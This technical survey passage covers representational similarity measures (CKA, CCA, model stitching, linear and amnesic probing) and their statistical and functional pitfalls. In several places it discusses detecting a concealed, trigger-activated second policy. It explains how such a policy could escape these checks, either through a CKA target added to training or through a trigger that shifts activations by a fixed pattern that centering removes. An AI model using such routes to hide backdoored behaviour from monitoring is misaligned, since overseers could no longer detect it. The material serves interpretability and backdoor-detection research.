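### Why the largest directions dominate CKA

Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA in terms of principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance along X's i-th component and uᵢ the component's activations across the inputs, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for Y. Then

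CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢλᵢ² Σⱼμⱼ²).

The λs and μs weight each match by the product of two variances; without them, the numerator would be the sum of the squared canonical correlations. If Y is a copy of X with component k replaced by an unrelated component of equal variance, CKA falls by λₖ²/Σλᵢ². *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) derives the same quadratic dependence. For a representation with 99% of its variance in one direction and 1% in another, replacing the smaller direction lowers CKA from 1 to 0.9999. A second policy that used only low-variance directions could change those directions completely with almost no effect on the score.

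Ding and colleagues saw this insensitivity in BERT. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, until the change was larger than the difference between two BERT models trained from different random starting weights. They had to delete 97% of the components when they measured with CKA, about 85% with the Procrustes distance, and about 55% with projection-weighted CCA.

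Large but irrelevant directions can also lower the CKA between representations that otherwise match. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong noise to one of two identical representations can reduce CKA to the order of √(k/n), where k is the number of directions in the representation and n is the number of inputs. With 10 directions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1.

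CKA's emphasis on large directions helps with some comparisons. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten identical image networks from different starting weights, then tried to match each layer to its counterpart in another network by choosing the most similar layer. Linear CKA found the correct layer 99.3% of the time, SVCCA at most 15.1% and plain CCA at most 10.6%. In the same paper's test on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the best CCA score beat linear CKA at three of four positions within a layer, so the image-network result is not a reason to prefer CKA everywhere, though it is often taken as one.

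### Comparing two tasks in one network

Most of this research compares different networks. Within one network, comparing a shared layer's activity for two tasks on the same inputs is uninformative. Suppose a network names the animal in a photograph through one output and tells day from night through another. A hidden layer that feeds both outputs produces a single matrix of activity for a given set of photographs. Comparing the two tasks at that layer means comparing the matrix with itself, so CKA is exactly 1, even if the two outputs depend on entirely different units. An informative score requires varying something other than the output, and there are three common choices.

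Comparing a layer's activity on the same reference inputs before and after the network learns task B measures how much learning B changed the representation of those inputs. Ramasesh and colleagues used CKA in this way to show that forgetting changed the later layers most. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 language model with versions trained further on a new task, using random Wikipedia paragraphs as reference inputs. It used a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbors in both representations. Similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after training on example answers, although both versions did about equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning also caused less forgetting.

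Changes in activity may still poorly predict how much a network forgets. In a small image network, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the distance between old and new activations explained 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting, while the change in the network's output distribution on the new task explained 96%. Their comparison did not include CKA.

A before-and-after score near 1 also doesn't show whether the two tasks share features. The network may have learned B by reusing A's features as they were, or by using units that are inactive on A's inputs. Either would leave the representation of A's inputs unchanged.

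The invariances can also hide harmful changes here. If learning B made X's two units trade places, CKA would remain 1, but an output still connected to the first unit would receive the wrong signal. A score for comparing different networks has to allow for rotations because their units have no natural pairing. When one network is compared before and after training, each unit can be paired with itself, so the plain squared distance ‖X − Y‖² can also be used. For the swapped units, this distance is 2 after scaling, the same as for two unrelated representations.

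The second choice is to keep the weights fixed and vary a task cue, such as an instruction in a prompt. Each input appears once with the cue for A and once with the cue for B, giving matching rows of X and Y. The score then measures how much the cue changes the way a layer arranges otherwise identical content. For example, the small network of Shenfeld and colleagues receives an image and an extra number, which is 1 when the task is about digits and −1 when it is about clothing. Feeding it every image once with each number would give a suitable pair of matrices. Of the three comparisons, this is the closest to the problem of a concealed second policy, where the trigger is the cue. The triggered inputs should have their own matrix, because if they were mixed with untriggered inputs, their proportion would affect the score.

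Centering can hide an important difference between the two sets of activations. Suppose the cue's only effect on a layer is to add 10 to the activation of one unit on every input. Subtracting the column means removes this shift, so all the CCA scores and CKA are 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. Yet the shift could turn on units in the next layer that were previously at zero, starting a different computation. A trigger that worked by adding one fixed pattern of activity would not affect any of the five scores in that layer. The simplest remedy is to report the distance between the two sets of column means alongside the score. Leaving out the centering is less attractive because *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) found that uncentered alignment was a poor guide to how well a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs, would perform in a classifier.

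The third choice is to train a separate network on each task and run both on the same inputs. This measures whether the tasks lead to similar representations when they don't have to share a network, so it concerns possible rather than actual sharing. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The early layers were similar and the later ones less so.

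Such a score needs a baseline from pairs of networks trained on the same task, because different random starting weights alone can produce a low score. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on correct image labels and others on one fixed set of random labels. In the later layers, the networks that had learned the same random labels were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on correct labels.

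If two tasks have different inputs, the rows of their activity matrices no longer match, but within one network the columns, which represent units, still do. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing two sets of stimuli in one population of neurons as a use of CKA. Swapping rows and columns gives a score for whether activity varies along the same mixtures of units in both tasks. The score doesn't depend on what those mixtures encode, but it is more direct evidence of whether the tasks occupy the same directions.

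### Few inputs and many units

The scores in the four-input example would mean little if the inputs were a small sample from a larger task. CKA includes the dot product of each input with itself, which is never negative. In the first pair, these self-comparisons contribute 100 of the numerator's 128. Their share shrinks as the number of inputs grows, but with few inputs and many units they can make unrelated representations look similar.

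Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random matrices. When both have n inputs and p units, it reduces to

CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1).

For 4,096 units, unrelated matrices would score about 0.98 with 100 inputs, 0.80 with 1,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. The formula assumes that all units vary independently, but activity in trained networks usually occupies fewer directions, so the inflation is probably smaller there. Even so, when Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with human brain recordings, the standard score barely dropped after they shuffled the recordings so that the recordings no longer matched the images.

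CCA has a worse version of this problem. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score with CCA's invariance gives the same result for all full-rank representations that have at least as many units as inputs. Centering removes one dimension, so with four inputs, three units per layer are enough to guarantee a CCA score of 1. With two units per layer, one of the two correlations must be 1, so the 0.5 in the table is the lowest possible score.

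The standard correction for CKA removes the self-comparisons. Let K and L be XXᵀ and YYᵀ with their diagonals set to zero, and let **1** be a column of n ones. Define

h(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀKL**1**)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

The corrected score is h(K, L) / √(h(K, K) h(L, L)), which can range from −1 to 1. In the first pair, h(K, L) is (28 + 66.7 − 100)/4 = −1.33, while h(K, K) and h(L, L) are both (172 + 66.7 − 100)/4 = 34.67. The score falls from 0.47 to −0.04, so these four inputs, treated as a sample from a larger task, provide no evidence that the representations agree. If they made up the whole task, 0.47 would be exact. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise to a language model's representations produced a false gain in the uncorrected score but not in the corrected one.

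Recording only some of a layer's units causes the opposite error, making the similarity score too low. Chun and colleagues calculate that if two identical representations vary equally along 300 directions, sampling 200 units from each gives a corrected score of about 0.40. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, find the same underestimation for CCA. This is mainly a problem for neuroscience, because researchers with access to an artificial network can record the whole layer.

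The corrected CKA still has some bias, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not generally unbiased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance. It also studies a distance that uses the same quantities as CKA and has an unbiased estimator. When researchers record all the units, this distance is essentially h(K, K) + h(L, L) − 2h(K, L), with K and L each divided by its number of units. Unlike CKA, it has no fixed scale from 0 to 1.

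### Calibrating scores against chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity score. They shuffle the rows of Y, which breaks the match between inputs, and recompute the score. After 200 shuffles, they sort the 200 results together with the original score s and take the 191st smallest as a threshold τ, so that chance alone exceeds it at most 5% of the time. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated version is

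max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

If τ is 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.50, and one of 0.78 becomes 0.

Searching for the best match among many layers also inflates scores, because more comparisons give more chances of a high value. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by applying each shuffle to all the layers at once and recalculating the maximum. They tested the method on a well-known claim that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation for a score based only on which inputs are nearest neighbors stayed at about 0.85.

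Xiong and colleagues object that setting a zero point by resampling doesn't remove the bias from having too few inputs or units. They still recommend methods such as shuffling for testing whether their own distance is zero, because the usual way of estimating its uncertainty fails in that case.

Chance is usually too low a baseline for comparing two tasks in one network, because a layer before and after further training, or with and without a cue, will almost always be more similar to itself than to a shuffled copy. A better baseline for the effect of further training is the same network after an equal amount of further training on task A, and a better baseline for the effect of a cue is another cue of similar length and wording that doesn't change the task.

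## Whether similar activity means similar function

Researchers often take a high similarity score as evidence that two networks, or two tasks in one network, use the same function. This assumes that the score reflects every difference in activity that affects behavior, and that matching activity leads to matching behavior. Both assumptions can be false. A low score is also unreliable evidence of different functions, because networks that behave identically can have very different activity.

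### How well the scores track behavior

Ding and colleagues designed a test of the first assumption. They argued that a useful score should change when a modification to a network alters what it can do (sensitivity) and stay the same when it doesn't (specificity).

To test specificity, they compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. Such models behave much alike, so layer 7 of one model should resemble layer 7 of the other more than it resembles distant layers of its own model. Projection-weighted CCA failed this test because it placed layer 7 of the other model further away than any other layer of the same model. CKA correctly placed it closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same model. The Procrustes distance placed it closer only than layers at least four or five away from layer 7.

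In the sensitivity test described earlier, the researchers deleted principal components until a score clearly changed. They also trained a probe, a small classifier, to judge from the remaining activity whether a sentence was positive or negative. With all the components in place, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Score | Components deleted before the change stood out | Probe accuracy by then |
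|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA showed a clear change, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

Ding and colleagues then turned these two tests into a benchmark with 30,480 examples. For each set of representations, they chose the one with the highest accuracy on some test as a reference. They measured how far every other representation was from the reference, both in accuracy and according to each similarity score, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that less similar representations always differed more in accuracy. These are some of the results:

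| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe for positive or negative sentences | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and number of deleted components | The same probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Seed for further training | Sentence pairs on which a word-matching shortcut fails | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Seeds for original and further training | Sentences with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
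| Seeds for original and further training | Sentences with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Seed, in image networks | Corrupted photographs | 0.060 | 0.041 | Not computed |

(The image networks had layers with more units than there were inputs, which makes projection-weighted CCA meaningless.)

Both activity and probe accuracy change a great deal with depth, so any score that increases with the distance between layers would correlate fairly well in the first row. This makes the high correlations there less impressive. The last four rows are a better test of whether networks with similar activity behave alike, because they compare the same layer in separately trained networks.

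In the third row, scores that Ding and colleagues computed from activity on ordinary sentences partly predicted how the models would differ on unusual ones. Accuracy on the unusual sentences varied widely, from 0 to nearly 60%. On the numbers test and the corrupted photographs, none of the scores predicted much. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models' accuracies may have varied too little, or that differences from two kinds of seed may be harder to separate. These results are discouraging for anyone looking for a second policy, which also shows itself only on unusual inputs, because a high score on ordinary inputs may provide almost no information about it.

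### Changing CKA without changing behavior

CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compare a centered representation X with a copy in which some of the inputs have moved. The activations for a fraction ρ of the inputs stay where they are, and the rest all shift by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the CKA between X and the copy approaches

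ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ²),

where m is the mean activation in X of the inputs that stay, and λᵢ is the variance of X along its i-th principal component. (This is an equivalent form of their result.) The direction of the shift doesn't appear in the formula.

In the four-input example from the previous section, X is (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1), (−2, −1). Suppose the next layer outputs "yes" when the second unit is positive and "no" otherwise. Lowering the second unit by 8 on the two "no" inputs, from −1 to −9, moves them further from the boundary and leaves every output the same. But CKA between the original and shifted activity falls from 1 to 0.39. The unshifted inputs have mean (0, 1), and the two units in X have variances 4 and 1, so CKA approaches 1/√17, or about 0.24, as the shift grows.

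A single outlier can have the same effect. If one typical input out of 10,000 moves far enough away from the others, the limit is well below 0.01, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved.

Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect in an image network trained on CIFAR-10. They shifted the activations for one class of images without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA between the original and shifted activations dropped to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still classify both sets with more than 90% accuracy.

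They then trained the network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs as close as possible to the originals. Accuracy was 85.9% in the unaltered network, 85.5% after they made all the layers look similar to each other, and 85.4% after they made them look dissimilar. They also made the grid of scores between layers form pictures of a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In one of the altered networks, training had moved part of a single class away from everything else, much as in the theorem, although they had not specified that method.

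High scores can mislead even without manipulation. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA was fairly high between their early layers, but those layers detected very different patterns, and their features were not equally useful when tested with probes. CKA was probably high because even random weights preserve some of the similarities between the images.

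Ordinary training does not optimize a network for a particular CKA, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of these shifts may never occur in many applications. They write that they don't mean to cast doubt on the use of CKA in general. But they also point out that similar shifts can arise naturally. In large image networks, for example, a few dominant inputs were responsible for high CKA between many of the later layers.

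The reply is also weakest when a model's origin is unknown, the case Davari and colleagues specifically warn about. Someone who wanted to conceal a second policy could add a CKA target to the training objective. Even if nobody intended to conceal one, a trigger might greatly shift the activations for a small group of inputs. If a few of those were among the reference inputs, CKA could fall sharply, and the size of the fall would depend on how far the activations shifted rather than on how much computation was exclusive to the second policy.

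### One function, many representations

These manipulations are examples of a more general freedom to change a network's hidden activations without changing its outputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes this freedom exactly for two-layer linear networks. Such a network turns an input x into the hidden activations W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The two changes cancel in the output, but the hidden activations and the dot products between them can change greatly.

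Braun and colleagues derive all the weights that fit a given set of training data as well as possible. With these weights, the hidden layer can have almost any matrix of similarities between inputs, as long as it keeps the information that the output weights need. For example, a network that had learned where various items belong in a hierarchy still solved the task after they arranged its hidden activations in the shape of an elephant.

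A network can compute the same function with similar or dissimilar hidden activations, but one choice may require much larger weights. Suppose a network has to copy the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) to its output. Its hidden activations could be identical to the inputs, with a cosine of 0 between them. They could also be (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), which have a cosine of 0.99, and output weights with the rows (1, −9) and (0, 10) would still produce exactly the correct outputs. But the squared weights of this second network sum to about 184, compared with 4 for the first.

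Two conditions remove the freedom:

- The sum of all the squared weights is as small as possible.
- The sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared output weights is as small as possible.

Either condition fixes the hidden activations except for rotations and reflections, so the similarity matrix is unique. Networks that best withstand random noise in their weights satisfy the second condition, if the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled. In the copying example, adding a little random noise to every weight would raise the average squared error about 46 times as much in the second network as in the first.

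Neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data restricts the hidden activations. Input noise raises the error equally in both copying networks because its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁.

This matters for ordinary networks because many researchers train them with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The penalty pushes a network toward the first condition. Gradient descent may have a similar tendency even without a penalty, especially when the initial weights are small. So two networks that learn the same function in the usual way will probably have much more similar activity than the theorem requires.

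However, the theorem applies only to linear networks that have reached one of these minimum solutions, and a small penalty doesn't guarantee that a deep, nonlinear network will get close to one. The two conditions can also lead to different similarity matrices, so networks trained under different pressures could compute the same function and still score below 1.

Braun and colleagues tested a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits. After training from small initial weights, its hidden activity reflected the digit classes. They then rearranged that activity into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also tried changes that left the network's function exactly the same, such as adding units with no outgoing weights. The altered networks generally lost accuracy faster when the weights were noisy, as in the linear theory,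 although duplicating units partly averaged out the noise.

Regularization makes networks with the same function more likely to have similar activity, but even regularized networks with similar activity can have different functions. For example, one network might copy the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another swaps their two entries. Both can use the inputs themselves as hidden activations, and both then have the smallest possible weights. Their hidden activity is identical, but their outputs differ on both inputs.

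In their simulations, Braun and colleagues used linear regression, a common method for comparing networks with brains, to predict one network's activity from another's. Predictions were only slightly better on average when the two networks had the same function. The type of solution mattered more, because many other representations could be predicted from the activity of a network that was free to represent irrelevant features of the input.

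Similarity scores also strongly reflect how a network was built. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared 35 vision models trained on the same large image collection. They measured how well each score separated pairs of models with the same architecture and training method from other pairs. The average similarities of the two groups were 3.91 standard deviations apart with CKA and 3.95 with representational similarity analysis, a closely related score. CKA is therefore good at recognizing families of models, but a low score between two models may reflect their design more than what they do. Comparing two tasks inside one network avoids this problem, because the architecture is the same for both.

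### Model stitching

Model stitching tests more directly whether one network can use another's activity. A new stitching layer connects the early layers of a front network to the later layers of an end network. This layer is usually an affine map, so it can mix the units linearly and add constants. Researchers freeze both networks, train only the stitching layer, and measure how well the combination performs. If it performs as well as the original end network, the front network's activity contains the information the later layers need, in a form that a simple map can convert.

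Stitching and CKA can rank the same pairs of representations in opposite orders. In the first pair from the previous section, Y had the same two directions as X with their scales swapped, and CKA was only 0.47. A stitching layer that halves the first unit and doubles the second turns X into Y exactly, so the stitched network would behave just like the end network.

In the second pair, Y kept X's larger direction and replaced the smaller one, and CKA was 0.94. Suppose the end network's answer depends only on whether Y's new unit is positive, which it is on the first and last of the four inputs. Then no affine map of X can get more than three of the four answers right. CKA is still high because the direction that determines the answer has little variance.

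The two approaches are still related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the type of score that includes CKA, to bound the error after stitching. Any such bound must allow for a large error in cases like the second pair, where alignment is high but stitching fails.

The result of stitching depends on how researchers train the stitching layer. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two approaches:

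- **Task loss matching** trains the stitching layer to make the final outputs right. The targets can be either the correct answers or the end network's own outputs.
- **Direct matching** trains it to reproduce the end network's activations at the point where the two networks join.

Task loss matching can make unrelated layers look interchangeable, even though it seems the natural choice for measuring function. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that it can give very high similarity to distant layers that are known to work differently. In comparisons within one network, it often rates some other layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer is to itself. The main cause seems to be that the stitching layer produces activations that happen to give good outputs but are unlike any the later layers normally receive, a problem that direct matching doesn't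 have.

A more basic objection is that two networks can pass the stitching test while relying on different information. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with an added colored pixel that indicated the class. This network did little better than chance on photographs without the pixel. They stitched its early layers to the later layers of a network trained on the ordinary photographs, using images that contained both the pixel and the usual visual features. When they stitched at deep layers, every standard version of stitching gave high similarity. By that depth, the first network had already extracted the class from the pixel, so the stitching layer only had to convert this information into a format the second network could use.

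To detect such cases, they changed the images used to train the stitching layer:

1. Start with random noise and adjust it until the front network's activations are almost the same as for a real photograph.
2. Run the end network on this artificial image and record its activations or outputs.
3. Train the stitching layer to reproduce them from the front network's activations.
4. Test the stitched network on real images.

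If both networks depend on the same features, they will respond to the artificial image much as they do to the real photograph. But a network that uses only the colored pixel will respond this way even if the rest of the image is noise. The end network's response to that image has little to do with the original photograph, so the stitching layer learns a translation that fails on real images. With this method, agreement between the pixel-based network and the ordinary one quickly fell to chance as the stitching point moved deeper, while agreement between ordinary networks that differed only in their seed fell less sharply.

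Athanasiadis and colleagues also compared one form of stitching with CKA, on both ordinary and artificial images. They prefer stitching partly because its result is easier to interpret. It measures how closely the stitched network's outputs agree with the end network's, while a CKA of, say, 0.8 has no comparable meaning.

This preference is reasonable, but they acknowledge that there is no independently correct measure of functional similarity to check either method against. They judged the results partly by whether they matched their expectations about which networks should be similar. Their experiments covered only image classification, and no single way of training the stitching layer was best for every architecture. In one large image model, matching the end network's outputs on artificial images failed to recover a perfect match even when they stitched the model to itself.

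### Similar models and overlapping tasks

Almost all of this evidence concerns whether two networks are alike, which is a separate question from whether two tasks overlap inside one network. Even an accurate similarity score can fail to show whether tasks overlap. As the previous section explained, two tasks that share a hidden layer have the same activity there on the same inputs, even if they depend on different units.

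Some of the results do apply to a single network before and after it learns another task. Ding and colleagues made the same kind of comparison, between a layer and an altered copy of itself. Their deletion experiment means that a CKA close to 1 after a network learns task B doesn't show that it has kept everything task A needs. The shifts that Davari and colleagues studied mean that a low CKA doesn't show that the network has forgotten A.

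Braun and colleagues give another reason not to treat changes in activity as forgetting. They let the weights of a linear network move randomly among solutions with the same outputs. A linear classifier trained on the initial hidden activity soon stopped working, but the network still performed the task perfectly because its output weights had changed along with the hidden activity. Someone using a fixed probe could therefore conclude that a network has lost a task when only its representation of the task has changed.

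In the stitching experiment closest to the two-task case, Athanasiadis and colleagues joined the front of a network trained on ten ImageNet classes to the end of one trained on CIFAR-10. They added colored pixels that gave away the class but that neither network had seen in training. Standard stitching layers learned to use these pixels, so part of the apparent similarity came from the stitching layer itself. Training the stitching layer on artificial images greatly reduced this effect. The results are a reason for caution when comparing tasks, but the experiment used two separate networks, so it can't show how much of one network's capacity two tasks would share.

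Ramasesh and colleagues found more direct evidence. After a network trained on task A had learned task B, resetting its later layers to their old values undid much of its forgetting of A. In effect, they stitched the new early layers to the old later ones without a stitching layer. The result shows that the new early layers could still serve A, but not whether B used the same features in those layers.

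Researchers have to intervene on parts of the network and measure the effect on both tasks to find out whether similar activity means similar function. Some studies of language models do this when they compare the components that each task needs. If switching off a group of units harms performance on both tasks, both depend on those units, however similar or different the activity looks.

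## Probes: what a layer encodes and what the network uses

Researchers train a probe to predict some property of the input, such as whether a photograph shows an animal, from a layer's activations. Unlike CKA, a probe measures whether the layer contains the information needed for a particular task, but the network might not use that information.

To train a linear probe, researchers freeze the network, run labeled inputs through it and record the layer's activations h. They then choose a matrix A and a vector b to make

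p(y|h) = softmax(Ah + b)

as high as possible for the correct labels, where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Finally, they measure the probe's accuracy on new inputs. For a yes-or-no property, the probe reduces to a direction w and a constant c, and it predicts "yes" when w·h + c is positive.

### Measuring overlap with probes

One way to measure overlap is to train a network on task A only, then fit a probe for task B to one of its layers. High accuracy means that the layer's features would also be useful for B, but training on A may not have produced them, because even random weights preserve much of the input. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, fitted part-of-speech probes to ELMo, an early language model. Accuracy was 97.8% with the trained model and 95.7% when all the weights above the layer that represents individual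 words were random.

Another way is to fit a probe on one task's inputs and test it on the other's. If a probe that detects animals in daytime photographs also works on night photographs, the network probably represents animals in the same way in both. A failure is harder to interpret. If night photographs only shift one unit's activation by a fixed amount, like the task cue in the earlier example, the probe's direction still works but its constant is wrong, so it may detect an animal in every image. Refitting only the constant would show whether this is the problem. A trigger could cause the same problem for a probe fitted to ordinary inputs.

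Researchers can also fit a probe for each task to the same layer and compare the probes' directions. In a layer with two units, probes with the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8, so the angle between them is about 37°. Probes with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, although each probe depends equally on both units. If a probe has several classes, its directions span a subspace, and researchers compare the subspaces using principal angles instead of a single cosine.

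The cosine between two probes depends on the scale of the units' activations. Suppose the first unit's activations become ten times larger and the next layer's weights on that unit become ten times smaller. The network computes the same function, but the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), and their cosine changes from 0 to −0.98. The correlation between the two probes' scores across inputs doesn't change, so it is a safer measure, although it also depends on how often the two properties occur together.

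Even with fixed scales, two probes can have a cosine of 0 and still use the same information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a layer that contains a yes-or-no label y twice, as h = (y, y). Probes with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, yet both recover y perfectly.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can be accurate because the probe itself has learned the task from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk with a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 real labels and used that label wherever the word appeared. These assignments have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which label goes with which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its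 accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorize almost any labels. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to identify individual words, which helps a probe memorize.

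However, accuracy on random labels depends on the layer as well as the probe, because random labels are easier to learn from a layer that identifies each word precisely. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that looked unselective because it reached 74.5% on random labels, but the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective of those compared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as a check on whether a layer encodes a property.

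### Description length

Voita and Titov measure how hard it is to learn a property from a layer, as well as how accurately a probe can predict it. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the layer's activations, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

In the online version, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, which takes log₂K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on these labels and use its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The total is

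L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and the sender transmits the first 100 without a probe, at one bit each. If a probe trained on those 100 gives every remaining label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, and the total is about 237 bits. If it gives them a probability of 0.6, the total is about 763 bits. A layer from which the property is easy to learn with few examples therefore has a shorter description length.

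In ELMo's word layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 93.7% accurate on parts of speech and 96.3% on random labels, so by accuracy alone the random labels seemed better encoded. But the online description length was shorter for parts of speech (173,000 bits) than for the random labels (302,000 bits). Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe designs, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. For measuring overlap, the description length of B's labels given A's features is probably more informative than accuracy, because it is closer to measuring how much A would speed up learning B.

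### Information that is present and information that is used

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined questions that a language model had answered incorrectly. In one test, a probe on the model's last layer still found the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, delete a property from a network's activations to test whether the network uses it. They fit a linear probe for the property, remove the directions the probe uses, fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does much better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection. They then measure how much worse the network does at its main task, and compare that drop with the drop from removing the same number of random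 directions.

They applied the test to BERT's last layer, with the words to be predicted visible in the input:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction before (%) | After removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Types of names | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
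| Starts of phrases | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing this information didn't hurt word prediction. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is too few to estimate a correlation well. When the words to be predicted were hidden, removing phrase-start information lowered prediction accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. Whether a network uses a property can therefore depend on the inputs.

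Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found effects of different sizes. To delete detailed parts of speech, iterative projection removed 765 of a layer's 768 directions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 14.6%, but removing random directions lowered it further, to 4.9%, so the test no longer showed that BERT used the property.

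Mean projection gave clearer results. For each class, it removes the direction given by the difference between that class's mean activation and the mean for all other classes. Removing 45 directions this way lowered word prediction accuracy to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, lowered it to 71.0%. BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but removing that information lowers accuracy by about 23 to 29 points, not the 82 in the original experiment.

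Removing too little is also a problem. Many researchers delete only the direction that a probe found, and conclude from a small drop in performance that the network doesn't use the property. In Jiang's example, h = (y, y), deleting the first unit leaves y in the second, where the network can still use it. Jiang tested this in small sequence models that had learned, among other tasks, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. In every case, a new probe fitted after the deletion was as accurate as the original probe had been.

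On two of the three tasks, deleting one direction reduced the models' performance by at most 4.9%. Iterative projection removed 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%. On the third task, which involved counting brackets, deleting random directions also did considerable damage, much as it did in BERT. Results also varied widely between training runs. In one run, no linear probe could recover the property after deletion, but the model still solved the task, perhaps because the information survived in a nonlinear form.

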